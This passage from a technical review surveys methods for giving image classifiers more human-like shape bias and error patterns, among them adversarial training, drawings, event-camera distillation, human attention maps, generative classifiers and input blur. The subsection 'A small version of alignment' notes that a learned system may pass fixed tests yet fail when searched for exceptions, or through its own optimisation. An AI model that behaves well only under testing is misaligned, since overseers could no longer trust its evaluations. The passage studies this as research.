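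Under the strongest versions of three standard adversarial attacks, the network's accuracy was 40%, 32% and 39%, compared with 17%, 13% and 11% for the ordinary network. These gains are less impressive than they look, because in the first and third attacks no pixel could change by more than 0.001 of the brightness range, about a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. Adversarial training often uses much larger changes, and in the same study one network was adversarially trained on changes about 16 times as large. Adversarial training also protected networks well against these attacks, though less well against random noise and most everyday distortions, and it took 4.6 times as long.

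This robustness may have a simpler cause than a preference for shape. The contrast step removes faint patterns from the early training pictures, so the network may learn to give faint patterns little weight. Adversarial perturbations are faint by design, and mild noise is faint too. The contrast step alone also improved robustness more than blur or colour did, which fits both explanations equally well. To tell them apart, one would need a network that ignores faint patterns but doesn't prefer shape.

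*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to networks that learn from videos without labels. The frames go from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, while staying in their natural order. Networks that went through this stage before standard training recognised objects and judged depth better than networks with standard training alone, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of picture.

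### Drawings and silhouettes first

A simpler staged method starts with line drawings. In *Learning More by Seeing Less*, Li, Liu and Lee (2025) used a program to turn photographs into drawings, trained a ResNet-18 on the drawings, and then trained it on the original colour photographs. Most of their experiments used STL-10, a small dataset with ten classes.

| Training of ResNet-18 | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings |
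|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 68.8% | 16.7% |
| Drawings only | 10.7% | 62.6% |
| Drawings, then photographs | 73.6% | 29.5% |
| Photographs, then drawings | 13.4% | 66.9% |

Training a network on drawings first improved its accuracy on photographs by almost five points. But a network trained only on drawings was no better than chance at recognising photographs, so it hadn't learned a general sense of shape that it could apply directly to them. After then training on photographs, a network lost more than half of its ability to recognise drawings. The drawings seem to provide a good starting point for learning.

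To test the augmentation explanation, the researchers replaced the drawings with photographs repainted in the style of Matisse, Mondrian or Picasso. Training first on these pictures also helped, but less than training first on drawings. Some of the benefit therefore comes from training first on any altered version of the pictures, and some is specific to drawings.

On the full ImageNet, with a different network, accuracy rose only from 67.9% to 68.8%. The network trained for 32 passes through the drawings before 64 through the photographs, and the extra training could explain some of this gain. Training on drawings also increased the number of shape answers on cue-conflict images, but the test covered only the seven categories that STL-10 shares with the usual sixteen.

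Silhouettes can be used similarly in contrastive learning, the family of label-free methods that includes SimCLR. In *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added a second training goal based on shape. A separate program cuts out the silhouette of the main object in each picture. The method then sorts the network's responses to these silhouettes into groups of similar shapes and uses the average of each group as a prototype. Training moves the network's response to a photograph closer to the prototype for its silhouette.

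The researchers tested this with a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes, using a simple classifier to predict the labels from the network's responses. After 100 passes through the images, the prototype method reached 70.2% accuracy, while six established methods reached between 61.7% and 65.8%. After 400 passes, it had gained less than two points and fallen behind all six, the best of which reached 77.2%. The groups of similar shapes matched the true classes increasingly well at first, then less well. Objects of different classes can have similar silhouettes, so past a certain point, grouping images by silhouette makes it harder to separate them by class.

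Li and colleagues therefore used prototypes for the first 100 passes and an ordinary contrastive method for the other 300. This network reached 78.0% accuracy, one percentage point more than the same contrastive method alone. But as with Stylized-ImageNet, the network with high shape bias was not the one with high accuracy. Only the network trained with prototypes throughout had a shape bias above 0.5, and its accuracy was 71.8%.

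It is also unclear how much of the early advantage comes from shape. The silhouettes give the network information about which part of each picture is the object, which the established methods don't provide. Learning to ignore the background could speed up training even if the network didn't use the outline. A control that marks each object's location without its outline, such as a plain box around the object, would help separate the effects of location and shape.

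## Steering through the training objective

Researchers can change the loss, the number that training minimises, instead of the training pictures. The ordinary loss depends only on the probability the classifier gives the correct label, but a different loss can penalise fragile features or favour evidence that people also use.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make with a small change:

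minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its label, θ stands for the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), δ is the change to the picture, and L is the loss. The attacker may choose any image in a small ball of radius ε around the picture. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so each training step approximates it.

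Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used typical settings in *The Shape of Events*, where no colour value may move by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. For a photograph of a cat, the training step begins by adding random noise within that limit. The program then computes a gradient, which shows whether raising each colour value would raise or lower the loss. It moves every value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value more than 8 levels from the original. It does this ten times, computing a new gradient each time. It then adjusts the weights once, to raise the probability of "cat" for the altered picture. Each adjustment therefore takes eleven gradient computations instead of one, which makes the method slow.

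An example shows why this makes a network rely less on fine detail. Suppose one feature compares the average brightness of a picture's top and bottom halves, and another compares the light and dark squares of a checkerboard with one-pixel squares. In photographs, the halves might differ by 50 brightness levels and the checkerboard squares by 1. An attacker can shift either difference by 16 levels, by raising one set of pixels by 8 and lowering the other by 8. This is too small to reverse the difference between the halves, but it can reverse the checkerboard difference in every picture, so that the feature indicates the wrong class. A network that relies on the checkerboard then has a high loss, and training reduces the feature's influence. The same happens to the predictive but invisible features that Ilyas and colleagues studied.

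Real photographs resemble the example because their fine patterns are mostly faint. Measurements by Kihara and colleagues imply that in ImageNet photographs, doubling the spatial frequency cuts the power to less than a fifth. But adversarial training works against faint patterns, whether they are fine or coarse. A thin black outline on white paper is fine but differs from its background by up to 255 levels, so an attacker can't erase it. The network can also go on using some cues that people would ignore, such as a strong colour covering a large area, which is hard to alter with changes of only 8 levels.

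### Five versions of ResNet-50

Geirhos and colleagues included five ResNet-50s from an adversarial-training project in their 2021 benchmark, model-vs-human. For these networks, ε limits the length of the change to the image (the square root of the sum of its squares, with colour values running from 0 to 1). A change of length 5, spread evenly, would alter each value by about 3 brightness levels. One of the five was trained with ε = 0, meaning no attack, and serves as a control. The table also includes the standard ResNet-50, which comes from a different source.

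| ResNet-50 | κ with people | Raw agreement with people | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 0.208 | 66.5% | 55.9% |
| ε = 0 (control) | 0.178 | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.203 | 66.8% | 55.1% |
| ε = 1 | 0.224 | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| ε = 3 | 0.239 | 66.3% | 53.0% |
| ε = 5 | 0.240 | 64.9% | 50.1% |

Shape bias rose with every increase in ε, and the most strongly trained versions had a higher shape bias than nearly all of the other networks in the benchmark. Their errors also became more consistent with people's. On this measure, the two strongest versions beat all 24 standard CNNs, the best of which scored 0.212. The strongest version scored 0.240, and only four of the 52 networks matched or exceeded it, all trained on at least 14 million images. People's consistency with one another is much higher, at 0.43.

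The gain in κ is also less certain than it looks. The standard version and the control are both ordinary ResNet-50s, yet their κ differs by 0.030, about half the difference between the control and the strongest version. Details of the training recipe could therefore matter nearly as much as the attacks. The strongest version also matched people's right-or-wrong results slightly less often than the control did. Its κ could still be higher because a less accurate network would agree with people less often by chance. Finally, one of the 17 image sets consists of cue-conflict images. A higher shape bias brings a network's accuracy on these images closer to people's, which raises the maximum possible κ.

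The stronger the adversarial training, the more accuracy the networks lost on ordinary, random distortions, with the most striking drop, 50%, on pictures turned by 90 degrees. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks made robust to small changes seem to become more vulnerable to large ones. The formula doesn't protect against rotation, which changes most pixels by far more than ε. Giving up texture may make rotated pictures even harder to classify, since rotation changes a cat's outline much more than the look of its fur. People easily recognise a cat turned on its side, so a network that fails to do so is making a mistake they neither share nor expect.

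### Several resolutions at once

Adversarial training finds and removes a network's weaknesses one at a time. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to get the same robustness by changing how a network receives a picture, while keeping the ordinary loss. Human eyes make tiny involuntary movements, so they never take in a single still image, and they see an object sharply or blurrily depending on where it falls in the visual field.

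To imitate this, the researchers copied each CIFAR picture, which is 32 pixels wide, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. They enlarged the copies to a common size, gave each one random noise, a shift of up to 3 pixels and slight changes in contrast and colour, and stacked them into one input. The network classifies the whole stack at once. An attacker's change therefore has to work at several scales and despite the noise, which is hard for a faint pattern of single pixels.

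The researchers also used the network's inner layers. When an attack makes the last layer classify a dog as a car, most of the earlier layers still respond as they would to a dog. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to each layer and combined the results using a rule they call CrossMax. The rule first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that an overconfident layer can't dominate. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores, and takes the third-highest remaining score as the result for that class. An attacker therefore has to change the scores from several layers to change the answer.

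On the standard suite of attacks, with a limit of 8 levels, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, compared with 74% and 43% for the best adversarially trained networks. The input stack alone gave 41% on CIFAR-10, adding the inner layers raised this to 53%, and combining three such systems raised it to about 72%. The attacks also tended to produce changes that people could interpret, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesized that any network for which this is true will be robust.

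#### A small version of alignment

Fort sees this work as practice for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human intentions and values. People can recognise a tortoise but can't write down how they do it, so they teach a network with labelled examples. The network then agrees with people on nearly every picture anyone thinks to test. But there are also huge numbers of pictures on which the two disagree completely. These are such a tiny share of all possible pictures that random testing never finds one, though an attacker who searches for them finds them easily. Fort expects the same of human values. People can't write these down either, and a system that has learned them from examples may behave well in every fixed test and still fail when someone, or its own optimisation, searches for the exceptions. He doubts that patching failures one by one will work for either problem,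 because there are too many failures.

Fort acknowledges that the vision problem is much easier to study than the problem of values. People agree almost perfectly on whether a picture shows a tortoise, so researchers can tell when a network is wrong, but people don't agree that closely on values.

#### The re-evaluation

The reported robustness was too high. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier with its published code and attacked it with methods adapted to its design. Accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The random noise and the voting rule had mostly hidden the network's weaknesses from the standard attacks rather than removed them.

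An early version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that that version's attacks exceeded the agreed limit by up to 20 times. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected version. Fort's preliminary test of a larger classifier gave more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so some robustness remains.

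The episode fits Fort's argument about fixed tests, since the classifier did well against a standard suite and badly against people who designed attacks for it. It counts against the hypothesis that interpretable attacks imply robustness. Zhang and colleagues point out that this network's gradients look meaningful to people although it is easy to fool. Making a network's mistakes easier to understand and making them rarer are therefore separate achievements. (Fort reports that a lecture audience, choosing from a short list, misread two attacked pictures just as the network did.)

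### Maps of where people find evidence

Researchers can also put human data directly into the loss. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses data from an online game called ClickMe. A player marks the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising the object, and the game reveals those parts to a neural network, which tries to name the object. Pooling many players' clicks gives a map of how often people chose each pixel. The collection covers 196,499 ImageNet pictures. People mostly chose parts of the face on animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

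A comparable map for a network shows how strongly its output responds to a small change in each pixel. Fel and colleagues compared such maps from 84 networks with the human ones, using rank correlation and setting the agreement between two groups of people at 100%. The best network reached 38%. Half of the networks did no better than a single average map, which mainly marks the centre of the frame whatever the picture shows. Above a certain accuracy, more accurate networks resembled people less. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as the patch-based BagNet-33.

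Their remedy, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty for the difference between the two maps:

L = λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖ + ordinary loss + λ₂ · Σ θ²

The network's map is g and the human map is φ. Pᵢ blurs a map and shrinks it to the i-th of several sizes, so the two maps have to match in broad outline as well as in detail. The function z rescales each map to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the plus sign keeps only the values above zero, so only the more important regions count. The last term keeps the weights small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two added terms.

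Harmonised versions of VGG-16, ResNet-50, a vision transformer and EfficientNet were more accurate than the same networks with ordinary training, and they matched the human maps more closely. The closer match is partly expected, since the penalty trains for it. But harmonised networks also matched people more closely on 200 pictures from an older game in which both players were human, so the effect isn't limited to ClickMe.

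These maps record where the evidence is but not what kind it is, so a network can focus on a cat's face and still identify the cat by the fur there. The maps also tend to highlight distinctive parts, so the penalty probably encourages a network to use local shape and ignore the background more than it encourages it to use the arrangement of the whole object. A harmonised network's evidence should more often lie where a person would look for it, which would help anyone trying to explain a mistake.

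### Judgements of similarity

Models can also be trained to match people's sense of which things belong together. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, started with an existing set of answers to odd-one-out questions, in which people saw three pictures and chose the one that fitted least. There were too few answers to train a large network, so the researchers used them to adjust an existing vision model, the "teacher", by transforming its internal responses to reproduce people's choices. The teacher correctly predicted 61.7% of new choices. Because people disagree with one another, no model could predict more than about 66.7%.

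The teacher then supplied artificial answers for ImageNet pictures, as many as the researchers needed. For each set of three, it gave a probability that each picture was the odd one out. The researchers trained other networks, the "students", to produce the same probabilities from their own internal similarities. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

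KL = Σᵢ qᵢ · log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where q stands for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's. If the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives one third to each, the loss is about 0.30. It falls to zero when the two agree. The student thus learns how uncertain people are about a question as well as their most common answer.

The largest effect was on comparisons between very different kinds of thing, such as an animal, a plant and a vehicle. Before this training, the networks chose the same odd one out as most people in 36 to 57% of cases, where guessing would give 33%. Afterwards they did so in 66 to 69%. They could exceed the 62% agreement among individual people because the target was the majority's choice. The networks also tended to be more uncertain on questions that took people longer to answer. For these comparisons, the correlation between a network's uncertainty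 and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

Classification accuracy also rose in 32 of 40 tests in which the networks had to learn new categories from one example each. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because networks misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

Training on odd-one-out answers may make a network's mistakes easier for people to understand. In an ordinary vision transformer, the internal responses to lizards resembled those to some plants and fruits, because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the training, they resembled the responses to other animals. If this carries over to the network's answers, it should mistake a lizard for a snake more often than for a cucumber, as people would. But the training only teaches a network which things are alike, and doesn't teach it which cues to use. A network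 could learn to group scaly animals with furry and feathered ones and still identify each animal by its surface.

### A camera that records edges

In Kihara and colleagues' main experiment, the teacher network was trained entirely on recordings from an event camera, a sensor in which each pixel reports only changes in brightness. When such a camera moves relative to a scene, edges produce a stream of signals and evenly coloured areas produce none. An existing dataset, N-ImageNet, contains event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs displayed on a monitor, so every recording has a matching photograph.

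The student, a ResNet-34, sees the photograph while the teacher sees the recording. The loss combines the correct label with the teacher's opinion:

L = (1 − α) · ordinary loss + α · T² · KL(teacher, student)

The weight α sets how much the student learns from the teacher rather than from the labels. The researchers used α = 0.2, which combines the two, and α = 1, which uses only the teacher. The temperature T, here 3, evens out the teacher's and the student's probabilities before they are compared, so that the teacher's less likely answers also influence the student.

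The comparison models were other ResNet-34s, including one trained adversarially and one trained on both ordinary and repainted photographs. The last column of the table summarises accuracy under attacks that change no pixel value by more than one brightness level.

| Training of ResNet-34 | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias | Sketches | Edge maps | Silhouettes | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
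| Ordinary | 73.9% | 0.212 | 23.7% | 10.8% | 3.3% | 6.2 |
| Event teacher and labels | 69.7% | 0.375 | 28.1% | 13.3% | 5.4% | 8.9 |
| Event teacher only | 53.5% | 0.487 | 24.5% | 11.5% | 5.4% | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | 66.0% | 0.572 | 21.3% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 24.1 |
| Ordinary and repainted photographs | 72.2% | 0.428 | 30.8% | 25.8% | 5.4% | 6.5 |

With the mixed loss, shape bias rose by three quarters and accuracy improved on all three kinds of texture-free picture, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about four points. Learning from a teacher doesn't by itself explain the higher shape bias, because a student whose teacher had seen ordinary photographs had a shape bias of 0.214. With a teacher trained on edge maps computed from the photographs, the student's shape bias reached only 0.270. The event teacher was a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 48%, which explains why the student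 that learned from it alone lost so much accuracy.

The adversarially trained network had the highest shape bias in the table and the lowest accuracy on sketches and edge maps. It classified fewer than half as many edge maps correctly as the ordinary network did. Its fewer training passes and simpler image alterations probably don't explain such a large difference, since it lost only eight points on ordinary photographs. The result agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that adversarial training raises shape bias without making a network better at recognising shapes. The network also lost 11 points when the researchers rotated the colours of the test pictures, which suggests that it relied more on colour once fine texture became unreliable.

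Event-camera training doesn't make a network more like people in every respect. In a second experiment with a stronger training recipe, the researchers cut the pictures into a 4-by-4 grid and shuffled the pieces. The ordinary network kept 71% of its accuracy and the event-trained one only 53%. Kihara and colleagues take such drops as a sign that a network relies on shape. But in Burgert and colleagues' experiment, which used only 16 categories, people kept 76% even with a 6-by-6 grid, so greater sensitivity to shuffling makes a network less like people. The cuts also create false edges, which may lower the accuracy of a network that depends on edges.

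The benefits shrink in larger networks, and the small gain against attacks disappeared with the stronger recipe. Filming a flat monitor also leaves out much of what an event camera could record in the real world, such as near objects shifting against far ones as the camera moves.

### Human-likeness and robustness in 144 networks

If human vision resists adversarial perturbations because of the features it uses, networks that resemble it more closely should resist them better. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* on 144 networks from the Brain-Score library, using 105 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a network's internal responses with brain recordings, some compare its behaviour with people's, and the rest measure performance on tasks such as classifying distorted pictures. They then attacked each network with changes of up to a quarter, a half or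 one brightness level.

Average human-likeness was a weak predictor of robustness. The average score on the behavioural benchmarks accounted for 5.7% of the variation in robustness to the smallest changes, and for essentially none at the two larger sizes. For the brain recordings, the figures ran from 9.4% down to 2.9%. At the two larger sizes, many of the behavioural benchmarks, which include error consistency, correlated negatively with robustness.

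Individual benchmarks did better. Among the performance tests, shape bias and the share of shapes named on cue-conflict images kept the strongest positive correlation with robustness under the largest changes. Hoak and colleagues conclude that models that classify by shape will be more robust, and recommend training networks to do well on such benchmarks.

That advice doesn't follow from the correlation. Some of the 144 networks had adversarial training, which raises both robustness and shape bias, so those networks alone could produce the correlation. In the ResNet-34s of Kihara and colleagues, training on repainted photographs doubled shape bias, from 0.212 to 0.428, but hardly changed the score under attack, which went from 6.2 to 6.5. Adversarial training raised shape bias somewhat more, to 0.572, and nearly quadrupled the score. The robustness seems to come from training against attacks,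 with the higher shape bias as a side effect.

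## Larger datasets, generative classifiers and blurred inputs

Some of the networks that behave most like people had no training meant to make them rely on shape. Researchers trained some on far more pictures, and others to generate pictures instead of labeling them. In the most striking case, researchers took an already trained network and only blurred the pictures it had to classify.

### More pictures

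Training set size affected accuracy more than anything else Geirhos and colleagues varied across the 52 networks in their 2021 benchmark. The table compares a few of the networks on the benchmark's altered pictures, which people classified correctly 72% of the time. BiT-M and SWSL are projects that trained standard designs on more data. Noisy Student is a large CNN that learned partly from labels assigned by another network.

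| Network | Training pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, BiT-M | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |

More training data made the networks more accurate but did not consistently make their errors more like people's. The ResNet-50 trained on 940 million pictures had almost the same κ as the standard ResNet-50. Noisy Student was 11 percentage points more accurate than people, but its errors matched theirs less well than the standard ResNet-50's did. CLIP was the only network whose errors matched people's clearly better than the standard ResNet-50's did.

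These averages combine two patterns. On sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures, people were more accurate than the networks, and a network's accuracy predicted its κ almost perfectly. On sketches, a few networks with large training sets, including CLIP, agreed more with people than with standard networks. On the other twelve sets, where the best networks were more accurate than people, more accurate networks did not have a higher κ. Unequal accuracy limits how high κ can be, which probably explains part of this difference, because a network that improves on sketches moves towards human accuracy, while one that improves on noisy pictures may move away from it.

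Geirhos and colleagues suggest that data matters so much because every dataset contains shortcuts that any sufficiently flexible network will find. They tested this by comparing networks. On line drawings, κ was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different designs but learned from the same photographs. It was only 0.10 between two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on repainted ones. On sketches the figures were 0.74 and 0.44, but on silhouettes they were nearly equal (0.71 and 0.67). Differences in accuracy may exaggerate the contrast, since a network trained on repainted photographs is likely to be much better at classifying some of these pictures.

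### Why CLIP came out ahead

CLIP differs from a standard network in its data, its training task and, in the version tested, its design. One part converts a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training brings the two lists closer when the text is the picture's caption. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the closest.

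Geirhos and colleagues tested three explanations for CLIP's lead. Dataset size alone probably doesn't explain it, because Noisy Student had nearly as much data and a far lower κ. But the comparison is imperfect because a network produced Noisy Student's extra labels, while CLIP's came from the web.

Better labels were another possibility, because about 6% of ImageNet's labels are plainly wrong. The researchers had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, then trained one new ResNet-50 on CLIP's top answers and another on its full set of probabilities. Neither was more robust than a ResNet-50 trained on the original labels.

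Finally, they looked at CLIP's training task, matching pictures with captions. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 did surprisingly badly on the altered pictures, so the researchers conclude that the task helps only in combination with a vision transformer. They didn't retrain CLIP's transformer on a different dataset, so these tests don't show how much the particular pictures and captions contributed.

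Size had a clearer effect on shape bias. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced ViT-22B, which has more than five times as many weights as the largest earlier vision transformer of its type. Its shape bias of 0.87 was a record at the time. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) gives scores for three versions, fine-tuned on pictures of different sizes. The version with the record shape bias was less exceptional in its errors, with a κ of 0.26, slightly below CLIP's 0.28, although CLIP's shape bias was only 0.57. The other two versions had κ values of 0.20 and 0.28, with accuracies of 84% and 64% respectively. Changing the picture size used in fine-tuning therefore changed κ by more than the difference between CLIP and a standard ResNet-50.

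### Classifying with a model that draws

All the classifiers so far are discriminative, which means that they go directly from a picture to a probability for each label. A generative classifier starts from a model of what pictures of each class look like, and asks under which label the picture in front of it would be most probable. If every class is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule makes the two questions equivalent:

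p(label | picture) is proportional to p(picture | label)

Jaini and colleagues turned three text-to-image models into classifiers of this kind. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, the noise-removing kind of program that produced the visual anagrams. To classify a picture of, say, a dog with the surface of a clock, the procedure adds random noise and has the model remove it given the text "A bad photo of a dog". It then does the same for "A bad photo of a clock" and the other 14 categories. The text that produces the reconstruction closest to the original wins. The procedure repeats this with different amounts of noise and averages the results:

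answer = the label y with the smallest average of w(t) · ‖x − x̂(x_t, y, t)‖²

Here x is the picture, x_t is the picture with noise level t between 0 and 1, and x̂ is the model's reconstruction. The weight w(t) is exp(−7t), so a trial with t = 0.5 counts only 3% as much as one with almost no noise. For Stable Diffusion, x is a compressed version of the picture. The third model, Parti, builds a picture piece by piece and gives the probability of each piece, so one pass per label is enough.

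None of these models was trained to classify images. The table also includes CLIP, both with one phrase per category and with the usual average over 80 phrases.

| Model | Width of input in pixels | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 64 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 256 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
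| CLIP, one phrase | 224 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 phrases | 224 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

All three generative classifiers had a shape bias within the range for individual people, 0.92 to 0.99. Imagen also had the highest κ reported at the time. The generative models used one phrase per category, so their shape bias is best compared with CLIP's 0.80, which makes the difference much smaller than it first appears.

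All three generative classifiers did much worse than people on rotated pictures, and they also struggled when asked to draw an upside-down dog. This kind of error is easy to explain, because the models can't recognise what they can't draw. Imagen also did badly on pictures after a filter removed their low spatial frequencies.

The method doesn't work with every image generator. A fourth model, Muse, did no better than chance even on clean photographs. When Muse couldn't produce a realistic picture of a class, it returned something close to the original, and the method chose that label because the distance between the two images was small. The method is also slow, since it needs at least one reconstruction for every possible label, and Jaini and colleagues don't regard it as a practical classifier.

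#### Noise as an explanation

Jaini and colleagues noticed that the reconstructions usually had no trace of the conflicting texture. They proposed that training with noise teaches a model to ignore fine detail, because noise hides fine detail first. Across 60 models, shape bias did correlate with accuracy on blurred pictures (0.59).

To test the idea, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with the same kind of noise. Its shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.57, and to 0.78 when they also added noise to the test pictures. They take this as evidence that noise is a crucial factor. But with noise in both the training and test pictures, accuracy on the altered pictures fell from 0.56 to 0.43 and κ fell from 0.21 to 0.18. Noise can therefore produce a high shape bias while making a network's errors less like people's. With clean test pictures, κ rose only to 0.24.

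### Blurring the test pictures

Wolff and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation for Imagen's results. Jaini and colleagues had used only the first stage of Imagen, which works on pictures 64 pixels wide, so they had to shrink every test picture from 224 pixels. A row of 64 pixels can show at most 32 pairs of light and dark stripes, compared with 112 for a row of 224. Shrinking therefore acts as a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail. A discriminative network given the same shrunken pictures might behave just as much like people.

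They tested this on OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a publicly available CLIP-type network trained on two billion captioned pictures. They didn't retrain it. In one test they shrank each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, then enlarged it. In another they applied a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings.

| | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures |
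|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The blur brought OpenCLIP's shape bias and accuracy to the human averages and raised κ well above Imagen's. The gap to the κ between two people was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for Imagen. κ improved on every type of altered picture. Part of the gain may come from the lower accuracy, which removes the cap on κ.

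Shape bias kept rising as the blur got stronger, but κ peaked and then fell. Past that peak, the network still classified by shape over texture but got more and more pictures wrong that people got right. The same blur raised both shape bias and κ for almost every network tested, including ResNets and Noisy Student. The effect was largest for OpenCLIP networks that divide a picture into small patches, perhaps because small patches make a network more likely to use fine texture. With a slightly stronger blur, a standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80, about what Jaini and colleagues had achieved by retraining a ResNet-50 with noise.

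This effect on κ is much larger than researchers have obtained by training on blurred pictures. Wolff and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a network to cope with blur, so that it no longer fails where people do.

OpenCLIP's weights didn't change, so its higher shape bias must come from features it had already learned, as with Mummadi and colleagues' frozen filters.

#### What people see in a fifth of a second

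The researchers use contrast sensitivity to explain why this much blur works best. To measure it, an experimenter shows someone stripes and lowers their contrast until the person can no longer see them. If the stripes disappear at 2% contrast, the sensitivity is 1 divided by 0.02, or 50. When people have plenty of time to look, they are most sensitive to stripes of medium width. When the stripes appear only briefly, they are most sensitive to wider stripes, and fine ones become hard to see.

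Wolff and colleagues estimated the contrast sensitivity of the benchmark's participants, rather than measuring it, from a formula for moving patterns that Kelly published in 1979. The benchmark showed each picture for 200 milliseconds. Such a brief flash contains a mixture of slow and fast changes in brightness, so they combined the formula's values over all of these. They converted the result to the benchmark's display, on which a picture covered three degrees of the visual field, and looked for the Gaussian blur that matched this result most closely. That blur had a standard deviation of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur with the highest κ.

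They also used the estimated sensitivity curve itself as the filter, which gave a κ of 0.365. This may be the best evidence for their explanation, because they derived the curve from older measurements of human vision, whereas they had found the 2.5-pixel blur by trying different strengths on the benchmark.

The match is approximate. When the researchers compared the two curves, they weighted each frequency by its strength in natural pictures, so the fit depends mostly on coarse structure. The best blur is also hard to reconcile with the noise experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, in which people relied mainly on a band centred at 28 to 56 cycles per image. A blur of 2.5 pixels leaves about 15% of the contrast at 28 cycles and almost none at 56. That experiment used grey, low-contrast pictures covered in noise, which may account for the difference. A network may also be able to use faint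 detail that a person would miss, and so need a stronger filter to be left with the same information.

If the explanation is right, the blurred network makes errors like people's partly because both lack the same fine detail. Someone who has time to examine a mistake can see that detail.

#### The learned filter

The last row of the table comes from a filter that Wolff and colleagues optimised for κ. They first worked out which pictures a classifier should get right or wrong to agree as much as possible with the participants. They then adjusted how much of each spatial frequency the filter lets through, to bring OpenCLIP's pattern of right and wrong answers closer to this target. For pictures that OpenCLIP was supposed to get wrong, they pushed it towards the wrong label it already ranked highest, so the filter didn't learn to reproduce people's actual wrong answers.

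The filter has 12,544 adjustable numbers, and the researchers fitted it to all of the benchmark's pictures, fewer than 12,000, keeping none for testing. They constrained the filter to be smooth and to let through as little as possible, but its κ of 0.38 still doesn't show how well it would do on new pictures. The filter's form is more informative, because nothing required it to remove high frequencies in particular, yet it became a low-pass filter whose output looks the same to the eye as the Gaussian blur's.

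#### How much of Imagen's behaviour blur explains

Wolff and colleagues conclude that Imagen's low resolution is enough to explain its agreement with people. The evidence for this is good when agreement is measured by κ. A discriminative network with equally small inputs had a higher κ than Imagen, and the two generative classifiers with larger inputs had a lower κ than CLIP with 80 phrases.

Shrinking the pictures can't explain why Stable Diffusion and Parti had a shape bias above 0.9, because they received pictures 512 and 256 pixels wide. Something else about these models must favour shape, such as their training data, their compression of pictures or the generative method itself. A direct test would run Imagen's method at full resolution.

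### Mixing the two kinds of training

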